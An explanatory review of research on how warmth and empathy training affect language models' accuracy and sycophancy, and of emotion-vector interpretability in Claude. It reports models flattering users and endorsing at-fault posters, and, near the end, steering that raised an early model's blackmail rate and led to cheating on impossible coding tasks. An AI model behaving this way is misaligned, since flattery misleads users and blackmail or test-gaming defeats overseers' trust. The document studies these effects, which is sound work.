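In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with "cold" replies that were concise, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and 79% of the differences were statistically significant.

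According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual error it introduced while adding warmth would probably have carried over into the cold replies, so rewriting errors are unlikely to explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

The control has weaknesses, though. The researchers acknowledge that cold replies differ from warm ones in directness and concision as well as warmth. They also trained the cold GPT-4o with a lower learning rate than the warm one because the cold model's training was less stable, and a lower rate tends to degrade a model less.

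Finally, they instructed three of the models to be warm, without changing their parameters. The losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent than after training. Qwen2.5-32B became less accurate in every condition, including by 9.3 points when the user stated a wrong belief and nothing else. Llama-3.1-70B improved on plain questions, from 78.1% to 82.5% correct.

### Training on the original replies

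Shi and colleagues argue that the Nature study should have included a control model fine-tuned on the original ShareGPT replies, with no change of tone. They assembled 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as in the Nature study, and made three versions. They kept the original replies in the first, rewrote them all with the Nature study's warm prompt in the second, and adapted the tone to the kind of question in the third. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters.

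Averaged over the three models, the scores on six of their eleven tests were:

| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| MASK (honesty) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| CounselBench (empathy, out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

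Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones, or more, on all five accuracy and honesty tests. Someone comparing only the first and third columns would have blamed warmth for the losses on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. This is a serious objection to studies that compare a warm model only with its untrained original.

Some individual results differ from the averages. On TriviaQA, training on warm replies lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen3 by 4 points more than training on the original replies did, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher with the warm replies than with the originals. Qwen3's honesty score roughly doubled after each of the three kinds of training.

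Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training data and the tests, because ShareGPT consists of long conversations while most of the tests ask a single question. That is plausible, but other features of the data may have contributed. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had been trained to reason at length before answering. Training it on ordinary chat replies may have weakened that tendency, which would help explain why its GSM8K score fell from 82% to 55%.

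### Matching the tone to the question

The adaptive replies were direct for facts and mathematics, firm when the user seemed mistaken, professional for medical or risky topics, and warm for emotional ones. Shi and colleagues also built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, some of which came from the tests' own training sets. GPT-4o answered every question twice, once in a uniformly warm tone and once in the tone for its subject.

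The losses were much smaller this time. DeepSeek's GSM8K score stayed at 82% with either tone. The researchers attribute this to the closer match between training and tests, but the second dataset was also less than a third the size of the first and had a different author. Either difference could have reduced the losses.

Adaptive tone brought some gains. Llama disagreed with the user's stated opinion in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%, while uniform warmth didn't change the rate. Llama also gave safe replies more often, up from 81% to 89%. But its coding score fell from 43% to 32%, and Qwen3's safety score fell from 93% to 85%.

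Uniform warmth still lowered the honesty score in this second experiment. MASK puts a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking for a persuasive article that the moon landing was a hoax, and compares the reply with what the model otherwise says it believes. The results were:

| Model | MASK before training | Uniform warmth | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
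| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Both versions used the same questions, so a mismatch between questions and tests can't explain why uniform warmth did worse in all three models. That result fits poorly with the paper's title. However, the second dataset had no version with a neutral tone, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from warmth hurting performance and how much from firmness improving it.

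### Rewarding empathy directly

Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, following the PERM method. The main part of the reward was the harmonic mean of a judge model's scores for resonation, expression and reception. If the model understood why the dog's owner was overwhelmed and replied warmly, but ignored her question about the dog's things, it might score 0.9 for resonation, 0.9 for expression and 0.3 for reception. The harmonic mean would be 0.54, compared with a plain average of 0.70.

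None of the three scores measures factual accuracy. A smaller term in the reward depends on the judge's assessment of accuracy, but the judge has no correct answer to check against.

After training, the model's empathy score on CounselBench, a set of mental health questions, rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points, to 29% and 20%. The reward did not target sycophancy, and the model sided with the user in about 96% of cases before training and 97% afterwards. Most other scores barely changed, but coding improved by 4 points.

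The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and it included only one training run. It also lacks the kind of control they asked for in the Nature study. Without a second model trained on the same prompts with a different reward, the experiment can't show whether rewarding empathy caused the falls or whether any such training would have.

### How much of the loss is due to warmth?

The cold models' results answer much of the mismatch objection, at least for larger models. The cold models learned from the same ShareGPT conversations as the warm ones, so if those conversations alone reduced accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

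Training in the cold style might have offset any damage from training on the conversations, because the tests asked short factual questions that call for direct answers. This may have happened with Llama-3.1-70B, which became more accurate than the original. But Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original scores, so the harm and the benefit would have had to cancel out almost exactly in both models.

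Prompting for warmth provides separate evidence, because it involves no training data. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five increasingly warm prompts, and its GSM8K score fell at every step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. The Nature study's warm prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on a test of medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Warmth by itself can evidently reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

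Shi and colleagues also trained with ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate that the Nature team used for its open models. They used only models with about 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both teams fine-tuned, was the one model that clearly lost general knowledge in the Nature study. Shi and colleagues' control may therefore show more damage than training on the original replies would have caused in the Nature study, particularly to a model with 70 billion parameters.

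Their tests were also less suited to detecting an increase in sycophancy. They used opinion questions about politics, philosophy and AI research, on which the models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before warmth training, leaving little room for an increase. The Nature team used factual questions, which left more room.

Shi and colleagues also didn't test how the models trained on original ShareGPT replies answered sad users, so the mismatch doesn't yet explain why sadness widened the gap in the Nature study. They did add emotional sentences to questions for the models trained on their second dataset. On TriviaQA, these sentences lowered the warm Llama's score by 5 points and the untrained Llama's by 4, while the warm DeepSeek lost 1 point and the untrained DeepSeek lost 4. Warm models therefore don't necessarily do much worse when users express emotion.

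The evidence suggests that warmth caused a good part of the accuracy loss in the Nature study's larger models. In small models with heavier training, fine-tuning itself may account for most of the loss. Researchers could settle the matter by training the Nature study's five models, using the same settings, on four versions of the same conversations: the original replies, warm ones, cold ones, and paraphrases by GPT-4o that keep the original tone. The paraphrases are needed because GPT-4o wrote the warm replies, whereas ChatGPT wrote the originals. If warmth is responsible, only the warm models should become less accurate. If the mismatch is responsible, models trained on the original replies or the paraphrases should do about as badly as the warm ones. Repeating the questions with sad users would show whether the extra loss is specific to warmth.

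Asking current models for accuracy can also make them less warm. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that prioritised accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them validated users' feelings significantly less often when they should have. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this effect on two of the four models given it.

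*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports the same difficulty with adjusting a model's internal activity. Making the model less sycophantic also made it less warm, even after the researchers removed the overlap between the two adjustments. These results don't rule out a model that is both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

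### Accuracy and understanding

A model's factual accuracy doesn't show whether it understands feelings. It can get a question about a war wrong and still read the user's feelings correctly. Accurate answers in a fitting tone don't show understanding either. In the second dataset of Shi and colleagues, the tone depended on which collection a question came from, so a model could learn to be direct about mathematics and warm about mental health without noticing how the user felt.

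The original Llama-3.1-8B answered about 71% of questions correctly whether or not the user sounded sad. The warm version answered 70.5% correctly when the question came alone, but 58.1% when a sad statement came first. Other personal statements lowered accuracy less, so the sadness, or at least the wording that expressed it, was affecting the model's answers. The model was therefore using information about the user's emotion, but using it badly, since understanding that a friend is discouraged is no reason to give them worse information about a medicine.

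In some conversations, responding well to a feeling includes getting the facts right. Suppose the dog's owner writes, "I gave him a spoonful of plain rice last night, and I think that's what killed him." Her guilt rests on a belief that is almost certainly false. Gently agreeing with her would match her sadness but make the guilt worse. Telling her that the rice is very unlikely to have hurt him would be more accurate and kinder. A model that agreed would have either missed why she felt guilty or failed to use what it knew. The sad statements in the Nature study were unrelated to the questions that followed, so the study didn't measure how often a warm model would make this mistake.

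## Does empathy training teach models to side with users who are in the wrong?

The belief about the rice was a factual mistake, but users also ask whether they behaved badly. Suppose the dog's owner writes, "My brother wanted to come and say goodbye to him. I told him he'd lost that right when he moved away. Was I wrong?" A model could reply, "You were heartbroken, and you have nothing to apologise for." It could also reply, "You were about to lose him, so I can see why you didn't want anyone else there. But your brother loved him too, and I think you owe him an apology."

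Both replies are warm, but only the first endorses the user, meaning that it tells them they are not in the wrong and names no fault of theirs. A reply can also endorse the user coldly, as in "No. Your dog, your decision." Researchers therefore have to measure endorsement separately from warmth to find out whether empathy training makes a model side with everyone.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

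The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

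Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. But none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Both the training and the testing therefore relied partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to please people would have looked like an improvement.

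### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported how such replies affect the people who get them. They first gave 11 models posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases where readers had found the poster at fault.

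The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. They also rated the replies higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

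Another of the experiments, which used imagined conflicts, varied the reply's tone and verdict separately. The verdict significantly affected how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, while warm, human-like wording made no significant difference to either. This is a good reason to treat warmth and endorsement separately.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes that the comparison model in the imagined conflicts had instructions to be critical but polite. Its criticism may have made some people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

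### Measuring whose side a model takes

In *ELEPHANT*, much the same team (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark for this behaviour, which they call social sycophancy. They define it as excessively protecting a user's "face", or desired self-image. A model can do this by validating the user's feelings and views, being vague where the user needs clear guidance, accepting a doubtful description of the situation, or taking whichever side the user is on in a moral conflict.

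To measure the last of these, they took conflicts in which Reddit had judged the poster not to be in the wrong and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. Each model then gave a one-word verdict on each version. A model that clears both people is probably agreeing with whoever asks. On average, the 11 models cleared both people in 48% of conflicts, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

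Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models through both the developers' interface and the consumer chat pages. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides of a conflict 24 percentage points more often on its chat page than through the developers' interface. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides less often on its chat page (43.0% of conflicts) than through the developers' interface (82.3%). A rate measured through one route is evidently a poor guide to the rate through the other.

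ELEPHANT's validation score can't distinguish between the two replies about the brother, because both validate the owner's feelings. An experiment on endorsement needs to label replies by whether they point out a fault.

### Changing only the users

RLVER rewards a model based on a simulated user's final mood, and 24.6% of its training users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The model being trained isn't told which users these are. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model learns to work out who wants validation, endorsing those users and staying candid with the rest, or learns to endorse everyone more readily.

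The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RLVER's 500 user profiles, using a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.6, to play the users. They varied only the share of users who wanted validation, which was 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They trained one model at 12% and three at each of the other shares.

They then gave each model 1,000 posts from ELEPHANT's Reddit collection. Readers had found half of the posters at fault and cleared the rest. Two judge models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled each reply as endorsing the poster, challenging them or doing neither. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and where they agreed, each judge matched them at least 96% of the time on whether a reply was an endorsement. The judges called only seven of 52 warm replies that also named a fault endorsements, so the label didn't simply measure warmth.

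The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, according to the Qwen3.6 judge. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34% to 36%. For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 3.1 points according to the same judge and 4.4 points according to Gemma-4.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. Some versions of the posts ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with such a request and 12.7 without one. The best estimate is that the request prevented 13% of the rise, with a margin of error from none of it to about a third. Even before training, the request lowered endorsement by less than four points.

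Several checks support the mix of users as the cause. Models trained with more validation-seekers had also drifted further from the starting model, but they still endorsed more than models that had drifted equally far with fewer validation-seekers. Six more models were trained on a different reward, a judge's rating of the whole conversation made without seeing the user's goal or mood score. With this reward, increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% raised endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 with the mood reward. The rating isn't fully independent of the user's mood, because the judge could see how pleased the user sounded. The training conversations were in Chinese and the test posts in English, so the models hadn't just learned a few stock phrases.

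The size of the effect depends on the judge, though. With GLM-4-9B, a third and more lenient judge, the rise was only 1.1 points per 10 for posters who asked for honesty.

### A lower threshold

A model might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it needs less evidence to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, can separate these explanations. In this theory, the model forms a noisy estimate of how blameless each poster is and endorses the poster if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

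Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, and $F$ the share of at-fault posters. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive, and smaller ones become negative. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions that the two groups make. The threshold, $c$, is 0 when it lies midway between those averages, and a lower value means a greater readiness to endorse.

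The untrained model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones. Since $z(0.61) = 0.28$ and $z(0.34) = -0.41$, its discrimination was 0.69 and its threshold 0.07. The other two rows of this table are illustrations of what training could do:

| Case | At-fault posters endorsed | Not-at-fault posters endorsed | Discrimination $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (measured) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
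| Illustration: the threshold falls | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Illustration: discrimination falls | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

At-fault posters fare the same in both illustrations, so testing only their posts couldn't distinguish the two. The results resemble the first illustration. Increasing the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered the threshold by 0.46 with the Qwen3.6 judge and 0.69 with Gemma-4. Discrimination did not fall, and it rose slightly, by 0.12, with the Qwen3.6 judge.

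The trained model therefore still distinguishes posters who are at fault from those who aren't about as well as before, but it agrees with posters more readily. In the first illustration, if half the posters are at fault, the model gives the appropriate verdict on 63.5% of posts both before and after training. After training, it reassures more blameless people but also wrongly reassures more of those at fault, so an overall accuracy score would show no change.

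Discrimination of about 0.7 is unimpressive, and it concerns fault rather than what the user feels. Still, the result is relevant to whether models use the information they have, because training left the model's sensitivity to fault intact while changing how often that sensitivity led to criticism. Each trained model gives only one pair of rates, so the researchers had to assume that impressions of both groups vary equally. The split between threshold and discrimination depends somewhat on that assumption.

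### Averaging over users the model can't tell apart

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines this kind of problem in reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects those choices but is missing from the model's input. In its example, a college-admissions chatbot is trained on the choices of customers who mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The reward model's input includes the replies but not the customers' incomes, so the model learns to score information about grants poorly.

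They proved that, with unlimited data, the standard method ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a reply to the alternatives:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible replies, and $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. The rule counts how many people prefer a reply, but not how much it matters to each of them. A small inconvenience to most students can therefore outweigh a large benefit to a few.

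RLVER averages differently, because its simulated users give scores instead of votes. Suppose a quarter of them want validation, and they give these invented scores:

| Users | Endorsing reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Want validation (25%) | 90 | 40 |
| Want something else (75%) | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 67.5 | 58.75 |

Endorsement has the higher average score even though three quarters of the users prefer candour, because validation-seekers care more. With these numbers, endorsing everyone scores higher than candour once validation-seekers make up more than one user in eleven. With no validation-seekers, candour scores higher, which fits the finding that endorsement did not change in that case. The observed effect was gradual, perhaps because endorsement lowers other users' scores only a little when the fault is slight and more when it is glaring. A growing share of validation-seekers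 would then make endorsement score higher in more and more cases.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward makes a model agree more. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing with a user who is wrong, and $\Delta$ the average reward for its agreeing replies minus the average for its correcting ones. If training pushes only gently, with strength $\beta$, the probability of agreeing changes by approximately

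$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

In the invented example, $\Delta$ is +8.75 with validation-seekers and −5 without them. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a model that almost always corrects the user will change little. The researchers tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. On 30–40% of these prompts, public reward models scored agreeing replies higher on average. Picking the best-scoring reply from larger batches raised agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

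A model could avoid averaging across users if it could tell them apart, but in RLVER's setting, guesses at the user's goal from the opening message were right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model also rarely challenged users during training, so GRPO had few candid conversations to compare with endorsing ones. Even among users who wanted reflection or analysis, endorsement rose from 71% to 92%.

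### When the user's goal is stated

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with the user's goal stated, either in the models' instructions or in the user's first message. These models did learn to respond differently depending on the goal. They endorsed at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not the poster was at fault. With other stated goals, they endorsed at-fault posters 5 to 31 points less often than the untrained model did, according to the Qwen3.6 judge. They endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty only about 3.5 points more often than before training.

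So more information about what the user wanted made the model better at pleasing that user, but did not make its endorsement depend more on who was at fault. The model would tell the dog's owner she was right if she asked for reassurance, and might mention her brother if she didn't. Making models better at reading people may therefore not cure flattery, since a model that correctly infers that she wants to be told she did nothing wrong may tell her so. Relying on users to state their goal isn't a practical remedy either, because most people don't say that they want validation.

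### Released models and existing tests

Some empathetic models released by other teams show a similar rise. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their starting models did, according to both main judges. The endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1 with the Qwen3.6 judge, but by only 3 to 6 points for RLVER's GRPO model. The researchers had predicted that both the GRPO model and the larger MINT model would show the effect, but MINT's change was −0.4 points with one judge and +2.6 with the other.

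These comparisons are weaker evidence about the cause, because each model differs from its starting point in data, reward and algorithm. Kardia-R1, which shows the largest of these rises, wasn't trained on simulated users' reactions, so its tendency to endorse must come from something else, perhaps the GPT-4o conversations it learned to imitate.

The models trained for the experiment had increased their endorsement of at-fault posters by 6 to 25 points, but standard tests mostly did not detect the change. ELEPHANT's validation score never rose by more than 2 points, and in some models it fell by as much as 8, because ELEPHANT usually counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply points out the poster's fault. Scores on a test of agreement with wrong factual answers stayed within about 4 points of the untrained model's. On EQ-Bench 3, the models scored between 48 and 58, and their scores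 were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. To catch the problem, a developer would need posts from both at-fault and blameless people, with and without a request for honesty.

### How far the result extends

The controlled experiment used one main model and one family of simulated users. In two versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with 50% validation-seekers, the rate of endorsing at-fault posters who asked for honesty also rose by about 20 points. But it rose by 6 points in a version trained without validation-seekers, so the mix of users doesn't explain the whole effect in Llama. Qwen3.6 both played the users and judged the replies, although Gemma-4 and the human annotators provide a check on that. The test covered single replies to English posts, and the verdicts came from one online community, whose readers heard only the poster's side.

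The experiment also doesn't show that real users have the same effect. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is consistent with that effect, since many people's approval was used to train one model, but nobody has published a test that varies what real users want while keeping everything else the same.

No one has a proven remedy. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop agreement from rising, but they did not train a model with it, and using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a mistaken user. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, and the results varied between training runs. In one run, a penalty made the model more likely to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty.

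They also suggest adding simulated users who reward being challenged. In the invented example, suppose a third of the other users (a quarter of the whole pool) wanted to hear about their faults and reacted as strongly as the validation-seekers, but in the opposite direction. Candour would again score higher on average, 65 to 62.5. But the model still couldn't distinguish between the kinds of user, so it would probably become more critical of everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong.

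## What happens inside a model when a user is sad

When a user writes that her dog has died and she can't decide what to do next, a model might reply, "I'm so sorry. You don't have to decide anything today." It could produce this by matching "died" to a stock condolence, or by representing her situation and working out why she can't decide. Researchers can change her message and compare the replies, but this distinguishes the two processes only if they lead to different replies. Researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes between reading her message and answering it.

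### Probing and steering

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can treat a pattern across these numbers as a direction and measure how far the activations point that way.

Probing means reading a concept from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for texts with known labels, such as sad and happy stories, and find a direction or train a simple classifier that separates them. If the direction or classifier also works on new texts, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

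Steering means changing the activations and watching what happens to the output. The usual method adds a multiple of a direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,\rho\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for a token, $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\rho$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and $s$ is the strength. If adding a "sad" direction makes the output sadder and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, activity along the "sad" direction can affect the output. The change is artificial, though, so it doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction. To test this, researchers can remove the direction and see whether the model gets worse at a task.

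### Emotion vectors in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) describes such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, more than 200,000 stories in total. Each story had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.

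They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\mu_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its emotion vector is

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}$$

Subtracting the average for all the emotions removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

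They then tested the vectors on twelve user messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. One closely resembled the dog owner's message: "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together", followed by a question about what to do with the dog's things. They measured the vectors at the last token before Claude's reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out, for example "sad" for the dog's death and "desperate" for an eviction notice.

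The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including one about a daughter's first steps and one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this consistent with a tendency to give empathetic replies. Because Claude seems to prepare a caring reply for everyone, the vector's activity is weak evidence of what a particular user feels.

### The Tylenol test

A message about a dead dog contains many words associated with sadness, so the researchers also tested messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the study, reports that as the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

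Other tests also kept most of the wording the same:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| The Tylenol dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 mg | The user feels great, has no pain and wants more | "Terrified" is more active at the higher dose |
| Whether a marriage has been "hard" or "good" lately | Plans for a big anniversary party | "Happy" is more active if things have been good, even during the description of the party |
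| Whether the user is or isn't feeling an emotion | The emotion word | The emotion's vector falls to near zero if the user isn't feeling it |

Changing the dose made no clear difference in early layers. The difference grew in later layers and peaked just before the reply. The model must therefore combine the number with the name of the drug rather than just count frightening words.

But the user in the table's first row says they feel great, so the "terrified" vector reflects the danger they are in rather than the emotion they express. Noticing that danger is far more useful than sharing the user's good mood, but researchers can't assume that an emotion vector represents the model's estimate of how the user feels.

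*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the vectors may mainly reflect situations. People describe situations in emotional language, so a model that represented only "someone with no way out" would still activate the "desperate" vector. Peiris cites a later Claude model whose "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. That example is weak, because a person who hadn't noticed the mistake would feel satisfied too. The general point is sound, since a method that starts from 171 emotion words can only find things that correlate with those words.

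The two readings lead to different predictions when people in the same situation feel differently. If the vectors followed only the situation, "sad" would be just as active for an owner who said she wasn't sad. The negation test counts against this extreme version, because the model took account of what the user said about their feelings. But that is much easier than recognising an unusual reaction the user hasn't stated.

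### Whose emotion the vectors represent

Activity along the "nervous" vector could represent a nervous user or a nervous reply. To distinguish the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. Activity along the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with activity just before the reply ($r = 0.11$). Activity just before the reply was also a better predictor of the reply's emotion (0.87, compared with 0.59). Activity along "loving" rose between the two points in every case.

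The researchers then generated dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. While Claude is replying, the second set represents the user's emotion. These directions are the closest thing in the study to an internal record of what the user feels, although they also seem to include how the current speaker might react.

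Neither set of directions is specific to Claude or to the user, since both stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude apparently represents its own character's emotions in the same way as anyone else's.

The vectors also reflect only the emotion that matters at that point in the text, not a person's lasting state. If a sad user asks for a funny story, the vectors will reflect the characters' emotions while Claude writes it. The researchers looked for a more permanent record by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content,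 so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

A model does not need a permanent record of a person's emotion because its attention mechanism lets it draw on earlier text. In 16 short texts about two people with different emotions, a later reference to one person reactivated the model's representation of that person's emotion and not the other's. Claude could therefore recover the owner's grief from her first message whenever it became relevant. Behavioural tests of tracking can measure whether models do this reliably over a long conversation.

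### Turning up "loving"

The study's most direct evidence about warmth and sycophancy came from steering. When the researchers increased activity along the "loving", "happy" or "calm" directions, Claude gave in to users more often. When they reduced it, Claude became less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude explained how coincidences can mislead people, suggested a test, and said the fear was worth addressing whatever its cause. It called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love" when "loving" was increased by a tenth of the typical activation size, and rejected the belief more bluntly when "loving" was reduced by the same amount.

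This fits the finding that training for warmth can make models more sycophantic, and suggests one way that might happen. It also shows that the "loving" vector doesn't measure understanding, because the steered reply sounded kinder but encouraged the belief that was frightening the user.

Emotion vectors can affect a model's actions as well as its tone. In a test of an early version of the model, increasing the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, while increasing the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. On impossible coding tasks, increasing "desperate" led to more cheating, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues say Claude has "functional emotions", meaning it behaves in ways modelled on a person under the influence of an emotion, and internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They stress that this doesn't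 imply that Claude experiences emotion.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even the functional claim. It argues that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the study found only that Claude's vectors modulate its output.

The steering vectors came from the stories, and they resemble the directions for the current speaker's emotions more than those for the other speaker's. The sycophancy results therefore mostly show that the emotion of Claude's own character shapes its replies. They are much weaker evidence that Claude uses its representation of the user's emotion, which matters more for empathy.

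### Other models

Other teams have found similar directions in models that anyone can download. Six months before Anthropic's study, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for them in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, using neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. The directions carried over to eight collections of human-written text, including tweets, German plays and Hindi stories. Average probe accuracy was 39% to 47%, depending on the model and language group, which was above chance but far from reliable.

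Reichman and colleagues also changed how the models read a text's emotion. The models named the target emotion about 10% of the time before steering and 79% to 91% of the time afterwards. However, the researchers had trained a small network to make the model favour the target emotion's name, so this is weaker evidence that the model had been using those directions than if they had got the same result by simply adding a vector.

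Very small models can be steered too. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) tested nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 scenarios. Even GPT-2, from 2019, switched from angry to calmer text.

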